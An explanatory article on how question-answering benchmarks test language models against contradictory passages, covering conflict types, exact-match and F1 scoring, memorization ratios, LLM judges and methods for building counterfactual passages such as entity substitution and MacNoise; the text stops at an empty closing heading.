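# Testing question answering under knowledge conflict: synthetic and real contradictions, and the effect of their share on measured accuracy

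## Knowledge conflicts and the parts of a test

A knowledge conflict arises when a passage given to a language model contradicts what the model learned in training, or contradicts another passage given with it. Researchers mostly study knowledge conflicts in question answering, where a system receives a question and returns a short answer, usually a name, a date or a number. These conflicts matter in practice because chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now search the web before they answer many questions, and the pages they find are sometimes false or out of date, or contradict each other.

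*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a model is asked "Who did US fight in world war 1?" and shown a passage that begins "The United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917". Given both, the model answered "Germany". When the researchers replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage and asked again, the model still answered "Germany".

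A model can draw on two competing sources: parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from its trained weights (its parameters) alone, and contextual knowledge, which is the information in the passages supplied with the question. With the original passage, both sources lead to "Germany", so an observer cannot tell which one produced the answer. The altered passage no longer contains the word "Germany", so that answer must come from the weights, while "Taiwan" would come from the passage. The model may also give another answer that fits neither source.

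### Closed-book, open-book and retrieval

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, introduced the term "closed-book question answering", by analogy with an exam that a student takes without notes. They trained T5, a Google language model, to answer questions with no accompanying text, so every correct answer had to come from its weights. In open-book question answering, the model has passages to read.

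Those passages usually come from a search. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the now common arrangement its name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. Their system has two components. A retriever turns the question into a vector, compares it with the stored vectors of some 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia, and picks the closest chunks. A generator, which is itself a pre-trained language model, then writes the answer. In one version of the system the probability of an answer y to a question x is a weighted sum over the retrieved passages z:

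p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The weight p(z | x) is the retriever's estimate of how well the passage fits the question. The generator supplies the other factor, p(y | x, z), which depends on both the passage and what the generator's parameters store about the subject. The formula doesn't separate these two influences, so measuring how much each contributes requires a test with altered or contradictory passages.

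This version reads one passage at a time and adds up the results, so two contradictory passages never appear in the same input. Later systems commonly paste the top-ranked passages into a single prompt, so the model receives contradictory passages together. *ConflictRAG* (2026) treats this simpler arrangement as standard RAG.

RAG appealed to operators partly because they could update a system's knowledge by replacing the documents, without retraining the model. This works only if the model follows a new document when it contradicts an older fact stored in the model's weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model trained before the 2026 World Cup final. The model has learned that Argentina are world champions in men's football, and a prompt reporting Spain's victory over them in the final contradicts this. Here the passage is right and the model's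 memory is out of date, the reverse of the Taiwan case.

### Conflict with memory and conflict between passages

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, sort conflicts by where the contradiction lies. In a context-memory conflict, a supplied passage contradicts the model's parametric knowledge; Germany and Taiwan is a case of this. In an inter-context conflict, two or more supplied passages contradict each other. (The survey also has a category for models that contradict themselves when someone rewords the question. No passage need be involved, and it plays little part in the tests described here.)

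The two kinds of conflict can easily occur together. If the model receives the altered passage about Taiwan alongside the original about Germany, the passages contradict each other, and one of them also contradicts the model's memory. If the model then answers Germany, the answer may come from memory, from the original passage, or from the two combined. The answer therefore no longer shows which source the model used, as it did with a single passage. Studies of how models weigh sources against each other have to control for what was already in the model's memory.

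*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) observes that most earlier work dealt with conflicts between a model's memory and the text it is given. Researchers have since begun to study contradictions within that text as a separate subject. The causes of these contradictions range from misinformation to ambiguity in the question.

### Natural Questions

Much of this research takes its questions from *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), a collection of about 323,000 real, anonymised queries to the Google search engine. Each query is at least eight words long, and several people had typed it within a short period. An annotator was given each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results and looked on the page for a long answer, typically a paragraph, and within it a short answer, typically one or more entities. For "what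 color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph about Booth's looks, and the short answer is "jet-black".

Annotators found a long answer for 49 percent of the queries and a short or yes-or-no answer for only 36 percent. Conflict tests draw on the 36 percent because they need a short answer to alter or score.

Natural Questions suits the purpose because its questions came from people who wanted to know something and had no passage in front of them, so they mostly make sense on their own. They can therefore fairly be asked closed-book, which a test of context-memory conflict requires. By contrast, annotators for some older datasets, such as SQuAD, wrote the questions after reading the passage and often borrowed its wording.

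Tests on Natural Questions can differ considerably because researchers keep the questions and change the passages. Longpre and colleagues supply one passage, either the annotated one or an altered copy of it. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) supplies the five Wikipedia passages that a retriever ranked highest. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) uses up to ten Google results. A contradiction in the only passage poses a different problem from a contradiction in one of ten.

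### What a test consists of

Any test of this kind has six parts, and the Taiwan example has a value for each.

| Part | In the Germany/Taiwan case |
|---|---|
| Question | "Who did US fight in world war 1?" |
| Passages | One, with Taiwan in Germany's place |
| Closed-book answer | Germany, presumed from training |
| Gold answer (the one the scorer counts as correct) | Taiwan |
| Scoring rule | Exact match: the output must equal the gold answer, ignoring case, articles and punctuation |
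| Mix of items | Altered items only, each compared with its original |

Researchers cannot establish that a context-memory conflict exists without the model's closed-book answer, yet this is the part of the test they most often take for granted. A model that never stored the author of a book will repeat whatever author the prompt supplies, which looks just like deference to the context. Longpre and colleagues keep only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. This seems reasonable for questions from the model's own training set, but it is weaker evidence for others, since a model can get the answer right by reading the passage without remembering the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also query each model without the false statement.

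Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, are stricter, crediting a model with a belief only if it takes the same side under every rewording of the question and also rejects the opposing answer. A single yes-or-no question is not enough, because models tend to agree with whatever the questioner asserts. The paper treats the beliefs found this way as a lower bound. These checks must be repeated for each model because, as Xu and colleagues note, a passage that contradicts one model's knowledge may agree with another's.

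The gold answer depends on what the test is for. Longpre and colleagues use the false answer, Taiwan, because they want to know whether a model follows the document it receives. Hong and colleagues alter passages by the same method but keep the original answer as gold, because their altered passages stand for misinformation that a good system should recognize as false. A model that always repeated the altered passage would therefore score 100% under the first convention and 0% under the second. Both conventions are useful, since an operator wants a model to follow a passage that reports a new World Cup result but not one that an attacker has planted. Accuracy figures from the two can mislead if they are compared without checking which answer counted as correct.

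A single gold answer does not always make sense. Some of Sun and colleagues' tasks require the model to report both the remembered answer and the one in the passage. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) let the desired response depend on the cause of the disagreement. The model should give the most recent figure when a source is out of date, and a neutral summary when the sources present different opinions.

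Scoring rules for short answers are mostly exact match and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. The remaining part of a test is its mix of items. If every passage conflicts with the model's memory and always supplies the gold answer, a method that just makes the model rely more on the passage will score very well, regardless of how it affects ordinary questions. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of earlier work in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*, and test on mixtures of conflicting and non-conflicting items. Other collections already contain both kinds, such as the one in *Consensus or Conflict?* (2025), which has 269 items with conflicting answers and 408 without.

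### Three meanings of "the proportion of conflict"

Once a test contains a mixture, its makers report how much of it conflicts. Papers use similar words for quantities with different denominators.

The **question-level conflict share** is the fraction of questions in a test set whose context conflicts. Yuan and colleagues vary this share by combining conflicting and ordinary questions in different proportions. *ConflictRAG* reports shares of 100, 75 and about 68 percent for its three benchmarks.

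The **passage-level conflict share** is the fraction of the passages supplied with a question that are counterfactual, meaning that someone has altered or written them to support a different answer. Liu and colleagues alter some of the ten search results for each question in one experiment and call this fraction the "perturbation ratio".

**Natural prevalence** is how often conflicts occur in unaltered retrieval results. Researchers have to measure it rather than set it. The same paper by Liu and colleagues measures it for Google search results. Annotators consider each result on its own, and a question counts as conflicting if any two results lead to different answers. By that standard, about 25 percent of unambiguous factual questions have conflicting results.

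The share of passages altered can differ widely from the share of questions affected. Suppose a test has 100 questions with ten passages each, and 200 of the 1,000 passages are altered to be false. The question-level share is 20 percent if the false passages make up all ten for 20 of the questions, but 100 percent if every question has two. Either version could be labelled "20 percent conflict". If every passage contains some answer and the original answer is gold, a system that always gives the majority answer scores 80 percent on the first version and 100 percent on the second.

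Real labels need the same care. Hong and colleagues report tests at 0, 15, 25 and 35 percent altered documents, as a share of all the documents supplied with all the questions. Only about half of those documents contain an answer that the method can replace. To reach the top level, the researchers altered each replaceable document with a probability of 75 percent, which changed 3,471 of the 9,150 documents in their main test set, or 38 percent. Every question in that set has at least one replaceable document, so at least three quarters of the questions should have an altered one. Reading "35 percent" as the share of questions affected would understate that share by more than half.

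The share of questions with a context-memory conflict also depends on the model. Yuan and colleagues report scores for their Natural Questions data as a whole and for its conflicting and non-conflicting parts. The overall score is a weighted average of the other two, so the share of conflicting items can be calculated from the three scores. With the same questions and passages, it is about 77 percent for LLaMA2-13B, 88 percent for FLAN-T5-3B and 99 percent for OPT-6.7B. The OPT figure probably reflects a lack of knowledge more than strongly encoded wrong answers. The researchers note that the model has little knowledge, and any wrong closed-book answer, even a guess, conflicts with a correct passage.

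The share of conflicting queries in a test set does not show how common conflicts are in practice. Cattan and colleagues flag 297 of their 458 queries (65 percent) as conflicting, but they chose queries from collections likely to produce disagreement, and they warn that the distribution may not match what search engines return. Their count also includes 115 queries whose sources give different but compatible answers. Without those, the share falls to 40 percent. To find out how often contradictions arise in a live search system, an engineer would have to decide what counts as a contradiction and then sample that system's own queries.

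## Scoring the answers with exact match and F1

Most tests with short answers report exact match (EM), F1 or both. Both measures come from reading comprehension research, where researchers needed an automatic way to compare a system's answer with an annotator's. *SQuAD* (2016), which introduced the dataset of that name, defined them in the form that conflict studies still use.

### Normalisation and the two formulas

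The official scoring script, available as Hugging Face's *compute score*, first normalises the output and the gold answer by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and removing extra spaces, so "The U.S." becomes "us". EM is 1 if the two normalised strings are identical and 0 otherwise.

For F1, the script splits each string into words and counts the words they have in common, ignoring order:

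precision = common words / words in the output

recall = common words / words in the gold answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0 if the predicted and gold answers have no words in common. If a question has several gold answers, the script keeps the best score, then averages over all questions.

For the altered passage about Taiwan, the gold answer is "Taiwan". A model that answers "the island of Taiwan" has evidently read the passage, but its EM is 0, because normalisation removes only "the" and leaves three words, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.5. People lose points in the same way. The SQuAD paper reports an EM of 77.0 and an F1 of 86.8 when one annotator's answers are scored against the other annotators'. Most of the mismatches arose because one person included a phrase that another left out.

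F1's partial credit is misleading when the altered answer resembles the original. Suppose researchers change the date in the passage to March 6, 1917, ask when the US declared war on Germany, and count the new date as gold. A model that ignores the passage and answers "April 6, 1917" from memory gets two of the three words right. Its EM is 0 but its F1 is 0.67, higher than the F1 for "the island of Taiwan", which agreed with its passage. The same happens to a lesser degree with any two answers that share a word, such as the names of two universities. A high F1 on altered dates may therefore mean that the model kept giving the original answers, which the test was meant to penalise, and only EM would reveal this.

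*Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of both kinds of failure from SQuAD. "Napoleon" scores 0 against the gold answer "Napoleon's", because deleting the apostrophe leaves "napoleons". "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm". But "P is not equal to NP" gets an F1 above 0.8 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", a different statement. Human raters looked at pairs of answers that had failed exact match and judged 55 percent equivalent. They found acceptable answers at every level of F1 above zero, so an F1 of 0.6 does not mean that an answer is twice as correct as one with 0.3.

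Even deleting articles can make different answers match. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a benchmark of nutrition questions in Indonesian, uses the SQuAD rules, which remove the "A" from "vitamin A", so EM counts "vitamin" and "vitamin A" as the same answer.

Scores also depend on how many gold answers a question has. Bulian and colleagues rescored a system called Luke with a single gold answer per question instead of the usual three or so, and its F1 fell from 95.0 to 87.3. In a conflict test, if the original question has several accepted answers and the altered copy has only the name that the researchers inserted, part of the drop in score between the two would come from having fewer gold answers.

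### What the gold answer decides

The table scores five possible outputs for the altered passage, first with Taiwan as the gold answer and then with Germany.

| Output | EM, gold Taiwan | F1, gold Taiwan | EM, gold Germany | F1, gold Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Taiwan" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Germany" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "the island of Taiwan" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Austria-Hungary" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
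| "The passage says Taiwan, but it was Germany" | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The Taiwan columns measure faithfulness to the passage, and the Germany columns measure resistance to false evidence. Neither score determines the other, because some outputs fail both ways. (The United States did declare war on Austria-Hungary, in December 1917, so that answer is true and still scores nothing.)

*FIDES* (2026), which tests a method for making models follow retrieved passages, explains why a benchmark might mark a false answer as correct. On an ordinary benchmark, a wrong answer may mean that the search found a poor passage or that the model disregarded a good one. If researchers supply the passage themselves and edit the answer in it, the search cannot be at fault. This argument applies to tasks that call for contextual knowledge. Sun and colleagues found that the same passage can do harm when a task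 calls for parametric knowledge.

*Trust or Abstain?* (2026) avoids the choice by keeping the true answer as gold for every question and splitting the questions into two groups. "Context faithfulness" is accuracy on the questions where only the passage leads to the right answer, and "knowledge faithfulness" is accuracy on those where only the model's memory does. If a model always copied the passage, its average over both groups would depend only on the proportion of each in the test.

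### Memorization ratio, update outcomes and override rate

Longpre and colleagues sort the outputs on altered items into three groups by exact match: the original answer, the substituted answer, and anything else. If p_o is the fraction of outputs that give the original answer and p_s the fraction that give the substitute, the memorization ratio is

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

The formula leaves out the "other" answers. Suppose model A, on 100 altered questions, gives the original answer 20 times, the substitute 60 times and something else 20 times. Model B gives the original 5 times, the substitute 15 times and something else 80 times. Both have a memorization ratio of 0.25, although A followed the passage four times as often. A training method could lower the ratio just by making a model give some other wrong answer where it used to answer from memory. *SI-FACT* (2025) and *ParamMute* (2025)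 therefore report how often the model gives the original answer and the substitute, alongside the ratio.

Exact match labels some answers "other" when they are really variants of the original answer or the substitute. Longpre and colleagues read 40 "other" answers from items where they had swapped one name for another of the same type. Three were variants of the original answer, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", and five were variants of the substitute, so exact match had misclassified a fifth of the sample.

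Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, need different categories, because in their test the document is genuine and the model's closed-book answer is wrong. In one of their examples, a model says from memory that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, and the document says cholera. There are three possible outcomes:

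- **Correct update:** the answer given with the document means the same as the gold answer ("cholera").
- **Retained answer:** the answer is wrong and identical to the closed-book answer ("malaria").
- **Incorrect update:** the answer is wrong and differs from the closed-book answer ("typhoid", say).

Under these definitions, a model that repeats its old mistake in new words counts as having made an incorrect update, so the measured rate of retained answers is slightly too low. Some answers counted as incorrect updates are also not wrong. Kortukov and colleagues checked 100 incorrect updates by hand for one model on Natural Questions. They attributed 42 to the format of the answer. Another 10 were correct answers that differed from the gold answer, and in 13 the model was right and the dataset's label was wrong.

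The parametric override rate measures how often a model abandons a correct answer. Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, defines W as the set of questions that a model answers correctly closed-book, and E_c as the questions in W that it gets wrong when given passages of type c (all genuine, all false, or a mixture):

parametric override rate = |E_c| / |W|

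If models A and B had known all 100 original answers, their override rates would be 0.80 and 0.95, so this measure does count B's stray answers, but it does not show where an error came from. Yigit-Sert graded the responses by hand against the true answer and counted as an override any response that did not state it, whether the response was vague or copied a falsehood.

The rate is also well above zero without any planted passages. GPT-4o answered 74 of the questions correctly closed-book, but got 28 of those wrong when given three genuine Wikipedia passages, a rate of 0.378. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatically retrieved passages were noisy or incomplete. Only an increase above this baseline can be due to false passages.

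### Answers that report both sides or abstain

When a model detects a contradiction, the best response may be to report it or to decline to answer. Exact match scores both responses 0, the same as an invented answer.

One remedy is a looser string rule, such as the one in *FaithfulRAG* (2025), which counts a response as correct if it contains the gold answer anywhere. When the gold answer is Taiwan, this rule accepts "the island of Taiwan", but it also accepts "It was not Taiwan". It accepts "The passage says Taiwan, but it was Germany" whether the gold answer is Taiwan or Germany.

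*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) searches each output for the parametric and contextual answers and labels it parametric only, contextual only, both, or neither. Outputs with any of the four labels count in the denominator. In a check on 100 outputs from one dataset, string matching found both answers in 34. An LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade outputs) found both in 30 without seeing the string-matching results. A memorization ratio would have had no proper place for these outputs, which made up about a third of the sample. For each of the other labels, the two methods' totals differed by no more than two points, although close totals can hide disagreement about individual outputs.

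*Trust or Abstain?* gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then averages over the questions. A model with 60 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions scores 0.30. If it guessed on those ten and got three right, its accuracy would rise from 60 to 63 percent, but its score would fall to 0.26. How heavily to penalise a wrong answer is a judgement that depends on the application, and a much larger penalty might suit a medical service.

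Some papers use the names EM and F1 for a different calculation. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the set of answers a model gives with the set of correct answers. An F1 of 0.67 on a question could then mean that the model gave one of two correct answers and no wrong ones, rather than that it got two of three words right.

### Learned matching, human graders and LLM judges

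Bulian and colleagues used their human ratings to train BERT Matching (BEM), a classifier built on the language model BERT. It takes the question, the gold answer and the candidate, and predicts whether a person would accept the candidate in place of the gold answer. On held-out pairs, its predictions matched the raters' judgments 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 76.0 percent for F1 and 54.7 percent for EM.

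The 54.7 percent figure understates how well EM does on a full set of answers, because the researchers had removed every answer that matched exactly. EM therefore marked all the remaining answers wrong, and it agreed with the raters only on the 54.7 percent that they also rejected. On the full set of answers from a system called XLNet, EM gave an accuracy of 88.6 percent, BEM 96.0 and the human ratings 96.7. BEM also agreed with the researchers' own judgement on 87 percent of 300 answers to Natural Questions that had failed exact match. BEM has a known weakness with models that write their own answers instead of copying a span of text. If such a model adds a detail, such as a middle name or a more precise date, BEM generally accepts the answer even when the detail is invented.

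The choice of scorer can distort a conflict test even before it begins, when the questions are selected. Kortukov and colleagues use BEM to find the questions that a model gets wrong closed-book. EM would reject some correct answers because of their wording, and those questions would enter the test as conflicts. The model would reasonably repeat its answer, which would then be counted as a failure to update. When the researchers switched to EM and dropped their filters, the share of retained answers for Llama2-7B on Natural Questions rose from 1.4 to 7.3 percent. Because they made both changes at once, the effect of the scorer alone is unknown.

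LLM judges can handle longer answers. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic scores with human judgements of 1,288 answers. The average correlation was 0.22 for EM, 0.40 for F1 and 0.85 for the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B. The models being tested had reasoned step by step and often wrote more than the bare answer, which lowers EM. On HotpotQA, Mixtral 8x7B had an EM of 7.1 percent, while the Qwen judge accepted 84.6 percent of its answers.

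These were ordinary questions with one correct answer. Grading a response to contradictory sources is harder, because the grader has to decide how the response treats both answers. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) gives a model two contradictory Wikipedia passages and counts the response as correct only if it reports both answers, makes the contradiction clear and prefers neither. A response with only one of the answers is partially correct. If the question is how many monks know the recipe for Chartreuse, a correct response says that one statement gives three and the other two. Agreement between the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.58 to 0.88 depending on the prompt.

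Hou and colleagues then tried Llama-3-70b as a judge, and it matched the human label on 85.4 percent of 240 responses, but its errors favored Mistral-7B. It rated 39.6 percent of Mistral-7B's responses correct, while people accepted 20.8 percent, because Mistral often gave both answers and then tried to reconcile them. The overall agreement of 85 percent was not enough to rank these models. Over the whole benchmark, the judge put Mistral-7B first, ahead of Llama-3-70b, although Llama-3-70b had more than twice Mistral's rate of correct responses in the human-graded sample.

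Later studies report closer agreement between judges and people, sometimes on narrower questions. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, checked their judge against 150 human-labelled samples and found a kappa of 0.77 overall and 0.93 on whether a response recognised a conflict. *ListQA* (2026), which has no planted conflicts, breaks each answer into items, and its judge agreed with people on 92.8 percent of them. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) uses a human audit to correct the judge's totals, which lowered its rate of resolved conflicts from 52.5 to 51.2 percent. Cattan and colleagues use their judge to check whether a response suits the type of disagreement. For example, the judge should fail a response that presents different counts of visitors to the International Space Station as a debate between the sources.

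A judge is a language model with its own parametric knowledge, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies what happens when that knowledge contradicts the reference answer. Every counterfactual test with an altered gold answer creates this conflict. If the gold answer is Taiwan but the judge's training favours Germany, the judge may reject Taiwan, which makes the tested model look less faithful than it is. It may also accept Germany, which makes the model look more faithful than it is. High agreement on true reference answers, like that found by Ho and colleagues, does not rule out these errors. Researchers who use a judge on altered items would need to check its verdicts against human judgments of those items.

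## Synthetic conflicts made by changing the answer in a passage

Longpre and colleagues generated the passage about Taiwan with a program they wrote to turn ordinary questions into conflicts. Its method, called entity substitution, replaces every occurrence of the answer in a passage with another named entity. Researchers were still using this method in 2026, and several other ways of making counterfactual passages began as attempts to fix its faults.

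### How entity substitution works

The program starts with a question, its answer and a passage that contains the answer. It then takes four steps:

1. Software from the spaCy library checks whether the answer is a named entity and assigns it a type: person, date, number, organisation or location. The program discards any question whose answer fits none of these.
2. An entity linker matches the answer to its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, which lists the entity's other names. The program can also look up how many views the entity's Wikipedia page gets each month.
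3. The program picks a replacement according to a rule that the researcher has chosen.
4. It replaces every mention of the old answer in the passage and records the new answer as gold.

The type check removes a substantial part of the data. It would remove "jet-black", the answer to the question about John Wilkes Booth's hair, because it isn't a named entity. When Hong and colleagues applied the procedure to 8,757 held-out items from Natural Questions, 3,099 of them (35 percent) had no answer of a suitable type. Tests built this way cover names, dates and quantities, but not explanations or descriptions.

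Longpre and colleagues defined four rules for choosing the replacement answer. The table shows each rule applied to the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?", whose original answer is Saint Peter, and gives the researchers' own ratings of 80 to 100 passages of each kind.

| Rule | Where the replacement comes from | Example | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus substitution | Answers of the same type in the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
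| Type swap | Answers of a different type in the same dataset | the United Nations | 16% | not rated |
| Popularity substitution | Wikidata entities of the same type, within a chosen range of page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Alias substitution | Other names for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| No change | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

A passage counted as fluent if the new answer fitted the sentence grammatically, and as correct if a grader who read it with the question highlighted the answer the program had inserted. Type swaps replace the answer with one of a different type, and are deliberately absurd to test whether a model detects the mismatch. Alias substitution serves as a control because it replaces the answer with another name for the same entity, such as Saint Peter for Simon Peter, and so creates no conflict.

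Later studies mostly borrowed the corpus substitution rule, but about one in six of the passages it produced failed on grammar. In one altered passage, the US has "1000 sq metres farmers". Another contains the phrase "The His Airness River", because the entity linker had evidently confused the country of Jordan with Michael Jordan, the basketball player nicknamed "His Airness".

### What the swaps revealed about T5

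Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions with one retrieved passage per question, and did the same with NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. They then tested both models on altered passages.

With corpus substitution, the Natural Questions model gave the substituted answer in little more than half of cases at best. It kept the original answer up to 20 percent of the time, and the NewsQA model did so up to 75 percent of the time. Many other answers matched neither the original nor the substitute. The researchers read 40 of these and found that nearly half were made up. For example, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile" (correctly, "The Crazy Chicken"), the model answered "the oiled bird".

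The contradiction explains only part of this instability. When the program only substituted an alias, the model still gave a third answer at least 15 percent of the time on questions it had answered correctly before the edit. Any unfamiliar wording could change such a model's answer, so the editing itself probably caused some of the "other" answers under corpus substitution.

The memorization ratio also varied greatly with how closely the test resembled the training data. For the Natural Questions model, it was 29.5 percent on questions used in fine-tuning, 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in fine-tuning, and 1.5 percent on new questions with new answers. The model was therefore mostly repeating answers learned during fine-tuning on this dataset, and much less often those learned in pre-training. The 20 percent figure is a poor guide to a chatbot's behavior because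 a chatbot usually hasn't been trained on the user's question and its answer.

Larger models more often gave the original answer after it was changed in the passage. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the memorization ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent on familiar questions and answers. It also rose for the largest models on questions with new answers.

Fine-tuning on lower-ranked search results, which contained the answer less often, also made models ignore the altered passage more. The RoBERTa model, which can only copy a span from the passage, had a ratio near zero, as expected. But it still picked the wrong span at least 15 percent of the time on questions it had answered correctly before the swap.

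What the program inserted also affected the model's answers. On familiar material, the model was more likely to answer with an inserted name if the person was famous than if they were obscure. When the program replaced a date or a number with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such models may be somewhat protected, by accident, against obviously false text.

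Training could remove most of the model's tendency to answer from memory instead of the passage. The researchers added altered passages to the fine-tuning data, increasing its size by about a quarter, and the ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. Exact match rose from 32.9 to 40.0 percent on unaltered new questions with new answers, but fell from 70.9 to 64.9 percent on the training questions, where recalling the answer had helped.

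### Passages that a language model writes

Entity substitution changes only the answer, so the rest of the passage may still support the old one. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the example of a sentence that, after a swap, describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. When they asked ChatGPT for the capital, it still answered Washington, D.C. They suspected that such incoherence had made models seem more resistant to contradictory passages than they are, and therefore used ChatGPT to write false passages from scratch.

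Their collection, ConflictQA, takes short factual questions from a dataset called PopQA and true-or-false reasoning questions from one called StrategyQA. They built a separate version for each model under test:

1. The model answers the question closed-book and writes a background passage in support of its answer. The researchers discard questions to which it replies that it doesn't know.
2. They choose a contrary answer, which is another entity of the same type or the opposite truth value, and ChatGPT writes a passage supporting it.
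3. A separate classifier checks that each passage implies its answer. The researchers reviewed 200 of its verdicts and found 99 percent correct.
4. The model answers again after reading its own passage. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, because the model's belief was not firm. On PopQA this happened with between 2.3 percent of answers (Llama2-70B) and 16.6 percent (Vicuna-33B).

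This procedure checks each model's memorized answers more carefully than Longpre and colleagues did, but it doesn't require those answers to be correct. ChatGPT got 44.6 percent of the PopQA questions right and 44.4 percent wrong, and the wrong answers stayed in the dataset. In one example, ChatGPT named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage correctly names Otto Preminger. A low memorization ratio on ConflictQA therefore reflects both accepting false passages and accepting correct ones.

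For scoring, the model chooses between its remembered answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". This avoids the problems with string matching, but it puts the remembered answer back into the prompt, which may cue the model to recall it.

Xie and colleagues tested the same models on passages with swapped answers and on passages generated by ChatGPT. When given swapped passages, the models tended to keep their original answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2, but they mostly gave the contrary answer when given generated ones. When the prompt contained two generated passages, both for the contrary answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4. GPT-4's ratio rose to 65.4 percent when one of the two passages supported its own answer. The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model had kept its original answer despite a generated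 passage. Most involved common-sense facts that are hard to override, or passages that didn't directly contradict the model's answer.

Because the models were the same in both conditions, the experiment shows convincingly that the way researchers write a false passage can change the result. The evidence that coherence is the reason is weaker, because ChatGPT's passages also contain more support for the false answer than swapped passages do. One states that Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. It cites the French government's official website and adds that Néma has the royal palace and the seat of government. A swapped passage might state its false answer once, with no other support. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using coherent passages that make the false claim only once, in passing.

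#### MacNoise

Hong and colleagues had a practical reason to move beyond swaps. They wanted to train a detector for false documents, and they worried that it would learn to spot bad edits instead of false claims. They list three faults in swapped passages:

- **Context mismatch:** the new name clashes with its surroundings. After a swap, the founder of Victoria's Secret is Patrick Denham, but his wife is still Gaye Raymond.
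- **A single kind of error:** the program can replace an answer, but it can't deny it or offer several answers.
- **Accidental equivalence:** the program occasionally replaces a name with another name for the same person, such as Samuel Clemens with Mark Twain, and the passage remains true.

In the MacNoise dataset, GPT-3.5 wrote the training passages and GPT-4 wrote the evaluation passages. Each model was told to act as a novelist and rewrite a document so that the question has a different answer. The new document must still answer the question, keep the details that the question mentions, be about as long as the original, and leave out the original answer. If the original answer can't be removed, the model must rewrite the text so that it no longer supports that answer. The suggested methods are rewriting the passage, replacing the entity, or negating the sentence that contains the answer.

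The researchers then examined the retrieved documents for 64 questions, 146 of which contained an answer that could be altered. They sorted GPT-4's changes into four types:

| Type of revision | What GPT-4 did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Local revision | Replaced the answer and made small edits around it | 45.2% |
| Entity replacement with matching context | Replaced the name without creating a clash | 24.0% |
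| Global revision | Rewrote most of the passage | 21.9% |
| Additional context | Replaced the answer and added sentences to justify it | 8.9% |

A check for context mismatch found it in 27.5 percent of the entity swaps and in none of the GPT-4 passages. The share is higher than the 16 percent of corpus substitutions that Longpre and colleagues had rated as not fluent, probably because the two checks measure different things. The sentence about Patrick Denham and his wife Gaye Raymond is grammatical, so a fluency check on the answer alone would miss the mismatch, as it would with the Washington Monument in London.

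In later tests, GPT-3.5 lost more accuracy to MacNoise than to swaps, but FiD, a smaller fine-tuned model, did not. MacNoise was also no harder to detect. With about a quarter of documents altered, a detector trained on swaps detected 65 percent of the swapped documents in the main test set, and 96 percent of the documents it flagged had been altered. A detector trained on GPT-3.5's passages did almost as well on GPT-4's, at 63 and 97 percent. The detectors may have been responding to false facts or to traces of the method used to alter the passages. The training experiments suggest that the method matters to some degree, because the researchers needed to train on both kinds of passage to handle both well. Hong and colleagues warn that model-written text is still synthetic and can have its own artefacts.

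### Larger and more varied collections

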